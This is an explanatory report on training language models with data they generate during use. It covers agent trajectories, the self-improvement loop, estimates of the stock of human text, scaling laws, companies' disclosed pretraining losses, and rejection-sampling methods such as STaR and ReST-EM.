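# Training language models on the data they generate at inference time

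## How a model's use can become its training data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until it predicts existing text well. Most of that text has so far come from people, as web pages, books, articles and computer code. Once the model is in use, it writes answers, works through problems step by step, and issues commands to other software, which sends back results. Developers can save the text the model produces, along with those results, and train the same model on both.

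Many researchers see training a model on records of its own use as a way past the limited supply of human text, since the model produces new records whenever somebody runs it. But a model trained on its own output could also learn its own mistakes. How both could be true depends on what training does and what the records contain.

### Training, inference and memory

A model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, a rare word several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training starts from random weights and a corpus, a fixed collection of text gathered beforehand, which for current models can run to trillions of tokens. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the algorithm changes the weights $\Theta$ so as to raise

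$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ in the corpus and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account. The sum is high when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that people actually wrote. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answer at each position.

Finetuning is any further training that changes a pretrained model's weights. In supervised finetuning, developers collect prompts with good responses, and the algorithm makes those responses more probable, using much the same formula as pretraining. Reinforcement learning instead uses outputs that the model generates itself. The model produces several outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the outputs with high rewards more probable. The reward can come from human preferences. For mathematics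 and code, it often comes from a verifier, a procedure that judges an output, such as a program that compares an answer with the known solution.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on models that act by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with pretraining, where the model predicts each token from the real text before it, even if its own previous guess was wrong. During inference, the model's own tokens become the input for the next ones, so an early mistake stays in the text and affects everything after it.

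Inference does not change a model's weights. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function without memory, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, from a prompt to an answer. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because the software around it sends the earlier messages along with each new one. Everything the model receives (instructions, messages, files, the results of commands) makes up its context. The context is lost when the session ends unless the software stores it and sends it again later. Finetuning on records of use can put information from the context into the weights, where it is present in every session and for every user.

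### A coding agent repairs a failing test

An agent is a language model coupled to software that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The environment is whatever the commands act on, such as a website, a simulator or the room around a robot. For programming, *daVinci-Dev* (2026) defines a task by a repository (the files of a software project), a description of the problem, and a way to judge the result, typically a suite of tests. The agent isn't told which of perhaps thousands of files matter, so it has to search, read, edit and run tests. The commands are ordinary programming tools, which in *SWE-Master* (2026) include `view` for reading a file, `str_replace` for changing one and `pytest` for running tests. The attempt ends when the agent issues `submit` or reaches a step limit.

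Suppose that an online shop's code contains a function that adds up the prices in a cart, and that one of its tests fails. A short attempt at a repair might leave this record:

| Step | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Instruction: `test_total` fails, repair the code | Whoever set the task |
| 1 | Reasoning: run the tests first. Command: `pytest` | Model |
| 2 | `test_total`: expected 12.5, got 1250. `test_invoice`: passed | Environment |
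| 3 | Reasoning: a factor of 100 suggests cents. Command: `view cart.py` | Model |
| 4 | Contents of `cart.py`, which adds up prices in cents | Environment |
| 5 | Commands: `str_replace`, dividing the sum by 100; `pytest` | Model |
| 6 | `test_total`: passed. `test_invoice`: expected 12.5, got 0.125 | Environment |
| 7 | Reasoning: the invoice may divide by 100 as well. Command: `view invoice.py` | Model |
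| 8 | Contents of `invoice.py`, which divides the cart's total by 100 | Environment |
| 9 | Commands: `str_replace`, removing that division; `pytest` | Model |
| 10 | Both tests passed | Environment |
| 11 | Command: `submit` | Model |
| 12 | Full test suite, including tests the agent never saw: passed. Reward: 1 | Verifier |

The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. Trajectories are inference-time data, meaning records of what a model wrote or did while running, along with any response from the world, a checker or a user. Other examples are a mathematical solution with its reasoning and a mark for the final answer, a robot's movements with the camera images that followed, and a conversation in which a user corrects the model.

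It matters who wrote which line, because training treats the lines differently. In supervised finetuning the trajectory above becomes six examples, one for each of the model's entries, and each example pairs an entry with everything that came before it. The usual practice, according to *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), is to compute the training objective on the model's own tokens alone. The instruction and the environment's responses serve as context, and the algorithm does not train the model to predict them. That can leave out most of the record. *SoFT* (2026) describes a corpus of agent trajectories with 53.6 million tokens, of which 7.28 million, or about 14 percent, are model-written tokens used as training targets. (The share would have been higher had its makers not removed the reasoning text.)

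A general corpus is unlikely to contain the fact in step 8, that this particular shop's invoice code also divides by 100. Under the usual practice, that fact affects the weights only indirectly, through the commands the model wrote in response to it. *Don't Mask the Environment* proposes training on the environment's tokens too, with an adjustable weight. A deployed agent never has to write a test result, but predicting one requires anticipating what a command will do.

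Unlike the other lines, the verifier's line is never shown to the agent. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward is 1 if the final code passes the validation tests and 0 otherwise, and intermediate steps receive no reward. This reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The edit in step 5 broke the invoice, but its trajectory still has a reward of 1. If developers keep the trajectory for imitation, the model learns to make that edit too. For this reason, *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) calls for intermediate steps that are worth imitating, as well as a correct final repair.

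### The loop and its neighbours

The loop is the cycle in which a model generates data, some of the data are selected, and the same model is finetuned on them. In the example, the agent would attempt thousands of repairs, and its developers would finetune the model on the trajectories that earned a reward of 1. The slightly different model that resulted would then attempt more repairs. Data generated by the current version of the model in training are called on-policy data.

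"The same model" is meant loosely here, since a company may use the records to train a successor. In a comment reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), the writer Gwern argued that much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was to generate training data for successors such as o3, because every problem o1 solved could become a training example once somebody had cut the dead ends from the transcript. In the table's example, the edited transcript would show the model reading both files before editing either. Gwern was interpreting OpenAI's strategy from outside the company, but the comment describes the loop well.

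Several other practices resemble the loop closely enough that evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. The first is in-context learning, where a model can do better on a task because its context contains examples or notes from earlier attempts, with no change to its weights. The method in *DENSE* (2026) extracts feedback from an agent's trajectory, without any verdict on whether the attempt succeeded, and gives it to the same agent for a second attempt from the same starting point. Across four models, the pass rate rose by between 7 and 22 percentage points. Trajectories therefore contain useful information that an agent can use without training, but the benefit lasts only as long as somebody keeps supplying the feedback.

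Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Much of the published work on finetuning agents uses distillation. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes using trajectories from a stronger model as the prevailing approach, and part of the corpus in *SoFT* comes from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The data look exactly like those in the table above. But when the student improves, it may only be picking up abilities the teacher already had, which tells us little about what the strongest available model could learn, since it has no teacher. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the loop as the special case of distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model. The model generates candidate solutions and is then trained on those that pass a check.

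Developers also use models to write training text in advance, such as textbook-style passages or instructions with answers. If they do this once and add the text to a corpus, the text is synthetic data, but the process isn't a loop, because the newly trained model never produces the next batch. The text also doesn't have to include anything from an environment.

The last related idea is AI systems that do AI research. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, envisage models that run their own development without continuing human supervision. These models would collect and select data, update the weights and evaluate the outcome. The loop is one part of that scheme but does not depend on the rest, since human engineers can run every stage of the loop. A model can also help build its successor without the loop, for example by writing a faster training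 program. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement allows teacher models if the process runs automatically, so it includes some distillation.

### The argument of Plaat and colleagues

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Leiden University, makes a clear case for training models on the results of their own use. It divides the field into models that reason, models that act through tools or robots, and models that interact with one another. Better reasoning improves tool use, and agents that can use tools and converse can work in groups. The results of acting and interacting then become data for further training, which improves reasoning, and the cycle repeats. The survey calls this a virtuous cycle. The corresponding diagram in the book, which shares three authors with the survey, is captioned "Recursive self-improvement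 cycle".

*Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* argues that models can keep improving by training on data that agents generate. Models have depended on large datasets, which are getting harder to enlarge and improve, and the gains from training on them are reportedly levelling off. Agents generate new data by interacting with the world, and developers can train on these data to get past the plateau, "provided there is adequate grounding through human or automated validation and filtering". The claim is more tentative in the preprint's abstract, where such models "may provide a solution" to the shortage of training data, than in the journal version, where they "provide a solution".

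As evidence that the cycle can work, Plaat and colleagues cite programs that learned games such as Go by playing against themselves, robot-control models trained on sequences of their own actions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on its own solutions. They also note that most early work on step-by-step reasoning discarded the reasoning after producing an answer, and they put reusing it first on their research agenda. The cycle was therefore still partly a proposal in 2025. In the later book, van Duijn and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiers as a popular way to train models for code and mathematics.

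The argument needs five premises:

1. The gains from training on more human text are falling.
2. A model's use produces data that existing corpora lack.
3. Developers, or their software, can tell the good data from the bad.
4. Finetuning on the good data improves the model.
5. The cycle can be repeated, with further improvement each time.

The first claim gives a motive for the loop, but the loop could be worth running even if the claim were false, because a coding agent might benefit from practice however much human text there was. The survey's support for the claim is thin. It rests on a talk that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at a conference in 2024.

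The second and fourth premises are easy to confuse. An agent finetuned on its successful repairs may become more reliable at repairs it could already make occasionally. Many users would find that valuable, but it wouldn't show that the data contained anything new. To overcome a shortage of human text, the loop has to do more than improve reliability. Plaat and colleagues ask for data that are "sufficiently novel and challenging", and they argue that the novelty comes from the world's responses to the agent. In their view, an agent can in principle learn the full complexity of its surroundings, including the effects of its own actions.

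The online shop makes the third premise look stronger than it usually is. Its test suite shows within seconds, using few resources, whether the work succeeded, and nothing comparable exists for a conversation about a difficult decision at work. Raw records are also often poor. *AgentBrew* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, notes that most collected trajectories fail to carry out their instruction. Training on them unchanged would teach the model to associate the wrong behavior with the stated goal, so the method rewrites each instruction to match what the agent accomplished.

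The fifth premise is the most demanding, and the survey itself raises doubts about it. Success in one round of finetuning doesn't guarantee success in the tenth. Plaat and colleagues warn that errors accumulate over many steps of reasoning, and that training on dubious results may diverge or end in model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on uncurated model output. Their best precedent, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, needed careful tuning to keep its learning stable, and it could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. Van Duijn and colleagues note that few published works yet report stable convergence for language models that learn from their own inference.

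## Whether gains from human text are running out

The first premise of Plaat and colleagues, that the gains from more human text are falling, tends to conflate three claims: that the stock of human text is finite, that each further token improves a model less than the one before, and that progress in pretraining has slowed. Evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another, but one can be true without the others. A finite stock may still be much larger than any corpus in use, and progress in pretraining could speed up without any new text if somebody finds a better way to filter the existing text or train on it.

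### How much text there is

The usual estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to start using all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 percent interval).

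Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is on the web by multiplying quantities that are easier to measure or estimate. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion because the group simulated the whole range of each quantity, and the range for the number of pages, 100 billion to 1,200 billion, extends much further above the central value than below it. A separate estimate, based on the number of internet users and how much they post, gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines don't reach. The group treats this figure as an upper bound.

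Two adjustments turn this raw stock into an effective one. First, much web text is useless for training. The group concluded from published filtering experiments that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. Second, a model can train on the same text for more than one full pass, or epoch. The group assumed that repetition could multiply the value of the text by at most five. For example, if a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens.

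The date depends on demand as well as on the stock. In 2024 the largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which agrees with the group's median date of 2028. Because growth is so fast, the size of the stock has little effect on the date. If the web held 1,000 trillion effective tokens, the date would be only about 16 months later. A mistake in estimating demand could change the date by much more.

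The group has already had to revise its forecast once. In 2022 it predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, which came to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments by other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of available text fivefold. Others showed that repeating text in training did little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The 2022 forecast failed because developers learned to use text that the forecasters had not counted, and that could happen again.

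The date when human text runs out also depends on how developers use their computing power. For a fixed amount of training computation, a model reaches the lowest loss with about 20 tokens of text per parameter (one of the model's weights). Meta's Llama 3-70B, from 2024, used ten times that ratio. Training a smaller model on far more text, called overtraining, makes sense for a company that serves a model to millions of people, because it pays for every run and smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues project that overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up the stock of text by 2027, and that a factor of 100 would use it up by 2025. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that current frontier models are overtrained by a factor of up to 100. The text would already have run out if both this estimate and the projections were right.

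That seems unlikely, at least at Anthropic. In December 2026 the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a run of $10^{26}$ operations with 20 tokens per parameter would cover about 18 trillion tokens. With 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same run would cover about 180 trillion, counting repeats, still well short of 300 trillion. The Epoch AI projection had the largest runs reaching $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations in 2028, five hundred times as many. Other companies may train on more, but if Anthropic's practice is at all typical, the projected date of 2028 looks early.

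### What another token is worth

Developers measure pretraining by loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's loss. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. A token assigned a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one assigned 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so a lower loss is better.

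Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

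Each doubling of the text cuts the data term, the part of the loss due to limited data, by about 18 percent (a factor of $2^{-0.28}$, or about 0.82). Each reduction is therefore smaller than the last and takes twice as much new text. The data term is about 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported for Llama 3, and about 0.036 at 300 trillion, the whole estimated stock. That twentyfold increase would lower the loss by 0.048, so the model would give each correct token about 5 percent more probability on average. Adding one trillion tokens at 300 trillion would lower the loss by about 1/46 as much as adding them at 15 trillion.

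These constants were wrong, or at least badly fitted. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fit them poorly. Their refit agreed with the original paper's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, but the published formula did not.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
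|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data exponent $b$ | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Data penalty removed by doubling the text | 18% | 22% |
| Data term at 15 trillion tokens | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Data term at 300 trillion tokens | 0.036 | 0.011 |

With the larger exponent, each doubling of the text removes a larger share of the penalty for limited data, but under the refit there is much less penalty left to remove. Going from 15 to 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.021, less than half of what the original constants imply.

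Both versions are long extrapolations. The original models had at most about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, so 300 trillion tokens is about 600 times the largest amount tested. The formula does establish the shape of the curve fairly firmly. If models keep growing but the text doesn't, $A/N^a$ shrinks towards zero, $B/D^b$ stays constant, and the loss approaches $E + B/D^b$. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, before the loss levels off, growing models on a fixed stock of text could lower it as much as another hundredfold increase in computation would have with unlimited text.

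A small change in loss can mean a large change in usefulness. In OpenAI's measurements, which use different text, the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by only about 0.14, yet the two models are very far apart in what they can do. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a change in loss into a change in usefulness.

The formula also treats all tokens as equally good, although their quality varies. Patel and Han took one publicly known training recipe and one public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer corpora cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 corpus held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, whereas the 2025 corpus drew on the whole web and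 used a trained classifier to select the helpful pages. Better selection can therefore produce gains long after adding more text has stopped helping much. Patel and Han doubt that the 12.0 figure holds for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and perform worse if heavy filtering forces them to train repeatedly on what remains.

### Reading the same text again

How much harm repetition does was an open question until Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ran about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. With up to four epochs, the loss was almost the same as with the same amount of fresh text. After that the benefit faded. They described it with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

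$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs are worth about 3.7 times the unique text, sixteen epochs are worth about 10.6 times, and the value never exceeds about 16 times, however many epochs are run. Adding code to the corpus also helped. Villalobos and colleagues set their limit at a factor of five because getting close to the maximum takes so many passes that hardly anyone would pay for it.

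Under this formula, performance never declines, but in real training it can. A model that sees the same text often enough starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text rises. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a model on a fixed corpus with unlimited computation. Using 200 million tokens, they found that adding epochs and parameters in the usual way eventually made the model worse. Part of the remedy was stronger weight decay, an old technique that pulls the weights towards zero throughout training and so makes memorizing harder. The best setting was 30 times stronger than standard practice, and with it performance kept improving as models grew.

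They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further. They estimated that with unlimited computation, the full combination would match their baseline with 5.17 times less data. Running several models takes a lot of computation, but distilling the group into a single model eight times smaller kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging. They predict from their scaling laws that the saving in data will persist with larger corpora. If it does, developers have been using text wastefully, because until recently it was cheaper than computation.

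In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the text slightly on each pass so that the model rarely made the same prediction twice. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, a fortieth of the recommended amount. With plain repetition, the loss on unseen text reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose. Replacing 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original text, lowered the minimum to 3.841 at epoch 28. Reversing half the samples gave 3.910. The best combination reached 3.805 by replacing fewer tokens, reversing samples, and occasionally training the model to predict a token a few places further ahead.

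Some augmentations hardly helped. Cutting a passage into pieces and training the model to produce the middle one, a common technique for code, gave a slightly lower minimum loss than plain repetition but then overfitted faster. Every method eventually overfitted, so augmentation only delays the problem. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of augmentation, because the runs used a weight decay of 0.033, which is weak even by ordinary standards. Kim and colleagues had found that much stronger weight decay prevents much of the overfitting without any augmentation, so the benefits of augmentation and stronger weight decay probably partly overlap.

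All these experiments are tiny compared with training a frontier model. The 300 trillion token figure also can't simply be multiplied by the savings, because it already allows for repetition. Still, the experiments all show that the value of a fixed corpus depends heavily on how developers train on it, and that the usual methods leave some of that value unused.

### "Peak data" and the evidence since

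Ilya Sutskever said in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, which Plaat and colleagues cite, that the field had reached peak data. He said computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He compared text to a fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end.

The talk followed a month of pessimistic press reports. *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (The Information, 2024) reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (Bloomberg, 2024) described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. For nearly two years, outsiders could do little to check these reports because the companies kept their pretraining losses secret.

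That changed in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Pretraining loss is therefore the right kind of evidence here. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 took from the two companies' charts, except those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

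| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | GPT-3.5: about 0.99; GPT-4: about 0.91 | Claude 1: 0.313 |
| 2024 to early 2025 | GPT-4o: 0.904; GPT-4.5: 0.876 | Claude 3 Opus: 0.295; Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet: 0.279 |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2: 0.237 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.225 |

The two columns can't be compared because the companies measured loss on different text. Within each column, the figures largely support the press reports. Orion, which became GPT-4.5, had a loss about 0.03 below GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Anthropic's loss did not change over three successive Sonnet models. In the blog commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

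*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and from February 2026 by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The trend changed less for Anthropic's released models. From the last of the three Sonnets, in February 2025, to Fable 5.2, in the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by 0.042, about the same yearly rate as between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The loss is falling faster for the unreleased models, from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November.

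One reason to distrust the shape of OpenAI's curve is that the test text is a fairly small sample of the company's own code. Another, mentioned by thezvi, is that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide real progress in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more serious objection, that recent models train with more emphasis on code and so might have improved at code but little else.

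Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether this matters, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He measured their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones on every kind of text, so the results could correlate strongly even if one company had turned towards code. Anthropic's figures are perhaps better evidence against Ord's explanation, since a second company also reports a clear fall.

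A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress stalled and then resumed because the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this explanation is right, the stall had little to do with a lack of text, and the rapid progress that followed won't last. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.057 a year, which is slower than the 2026 rate but still more than twice the earlier trend. Anthropic's three Sonnets may have identical losses because the company reused a base model, or made only small changes to it, while it worked on other stages of training.

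Google's evidence is weaker. When the company released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited much of the improvement to pretraining and said he saw no barrier to further gains. He gave no measurements, and in December 2026 people were still asking Google to publish a curve.

AI progress was not slow even in the flat years. In Kaplan's comparison, as reported by 机器之心, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Among the open models Ivanov studied, scores rose by 6.9 points a year even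 with perplexity held fixed, about half as fast as the best open models' scores rose overall.

The claim that progress in pretraining has slowed is false as of December 2026, though it was a fair description of OpenAI in 2024 and most of 2025. The stock of human text is finite, but it has not yet stopped any developer, and the forecast date for running out depends on assumptions about demand that Anthropic's disclosures make doubtful. The claim that each additional token helps less holds up best. It follows from the formula under either set of constants, and the recent falls in loss don't contradict it, because a developer can lower the loss with larger models, better algorithms or better-chosen text without adding much text. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability.

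For Plaat and colleagues this is enough to motivate the loop, though with less urgency than talk of peak data suggests. Developers have good reason to look for different data because more of the same text adds little. But records of use are an alternative to filtering, repetition and stronger weight decay, which also get more out of existing human text. The loss curves don't show which approach works better, because they don't separate human text from model-written text. Patel and Han take it as obvious that the leading companies train on synthetic data, and warn that pretraining progress could stall if it adds little, since nobody is producing another internet's worth of text. If synthetic data already accounts for part of the fall in loss in 2026, that fall is both the best evidence against a plateau and evidence that model-written text can help.

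## Generating, checking and finetuning

The basic version of the loop needs a model, a set of problems and a verifier. Nobody has to write solutions. People only supply problems whose answers a program can check, such as exam questions with known results or broken code with tests. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The model attempts each problem $k$ times. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
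2. The verifier marks every attempt as correct or incorrect.
3. Developers keep the correct attempts and discard the rest.
4. They finetune the model on the attempts they kept, with ordinary supervised finetuning.
5. The finetuned model goes back to step 1.

The first three steps are usually called rejection sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it one of the "most widely used yet least documented" methods for training chatbots towards answers that people prefer. In this kind of training, a second model checks the answers by predicting human preferences. The textbook names OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the systems that used rejection sampling.

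### How many attempts a problem needs

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The average number of correct attempts is $kp$.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one correct in 64 attempts | Average number correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 96% | 3.2 |
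| 80% | almost 100% | 51 |

With 64 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds one time in 20 will almost always produce at least one correct solution to train on. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, 64 attempts usually produce no correct solution, and the problem drops out of the training data.

The calculation applies to one problem at a time. A model could score 5 percent on a whole set by always solving the same one problem in twenty and never solving the others. With sixty-four attempts at each problem, it would still solve only 5 percent of them.

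The last column of the table also shows a difficulty with step 3. A problem that the model solves 80 percent of the time contributes sixteen times as many examples as one it solves 5 percent of the time, so most of the finetuning examples would come from problems the model can already solve. A common remedy is to cap the number of solutions per problem. A cap of 10 lowers the ratio from sixteen to about three.

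Filtering changes the overall success rate but not the mix of methods among the successes. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by algebra in 4 percent of its attempts and by a diagram in 1 percent, and fails otherwise. Among the kept attempts, 80 percent use algebra and 20 percent a diagram. In the terms of *RL's Razor* (2025), rejection sampling yields the model's own distribution conditional on success. A model that copied this distribution perfectly would solve the problem every time, still with four algebraic solutions for each diagram. Real finetuning copies imperfectly, and nobody needs the old problems solved again anyway. Developers hope that whatever the good solutions have in common carries over to new problems. (Whether this gives the model new abilities is a separate question.)

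### From Hex to mathematics problems

The method is older than today's language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) presented a version called expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The "expert" was a tree search, a program that plays out thousands of games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that look promising. The "apprentice" was a neural network that proposes a move without looking ahead. The apprentice played against itself to produce positions, the expert searched for a good move in each one, and the apprentice learned to imitate the expert. The improved apprentice then guided the expert's next searches.

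The last step allows the cycle to continue, since an apprentice that only imitates a fixed expert is unlikely to become much better than that expert. On a 9×9 board, a search guided by the network won 97 percent of its games against the same search without guidance, while doubling the number of simulated games gave a win rate of only 56 percent. Later apprentices beat experts from earlier in training without using search. The final program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3 percent when MoHex ran ten times as many. The AlphaGo Zero team independently developed the same idea for Go and used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

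Repeated sampling can serve as the expert for a language model. A model is much better at solving problems with 64 attempts and a verifier than with one attempt. Finetuning gives the model some of that advantage when it has only one attempt.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to reasoning in ordinary language. They wrote only a handful of worked examples to show GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, how to reason step by step. GPT-J then answered each training question once, choosing its most probable tokens. Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, finetuned the original GPT-J on it, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

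They found that the loop eventually stopped improving the model, because questions it never answered correctly never entered the training data. They therefore had the model reason backwards from a given answer. For example, one question was where you would put your grapes just before checking out, with five options. If the model failed, they marked "grocery cart" as correct in the prompt and had the model produce reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and added the example to the training data, as though the model had reached the answer unaided.

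On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent when it reasoned after seeing a few examples. Ordinary finetuning on the answers alone raised its score to 60.0 percent. The loop reached 68.8 percent, or 72.5 percent with backward reasoning, close to the 73.0 percent scored by a finetuned GPT-3 about thirty times larger. Backward reasoning greatly sped up learning on addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1 percent to 32 percent after a single round, but it raised the score on grade-school word problems only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent.

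The ReST-EM method is closer to current practice. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. Each round generated 32 attempts per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct solutions for each. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities (here, good solutions) and fitting a model to them.

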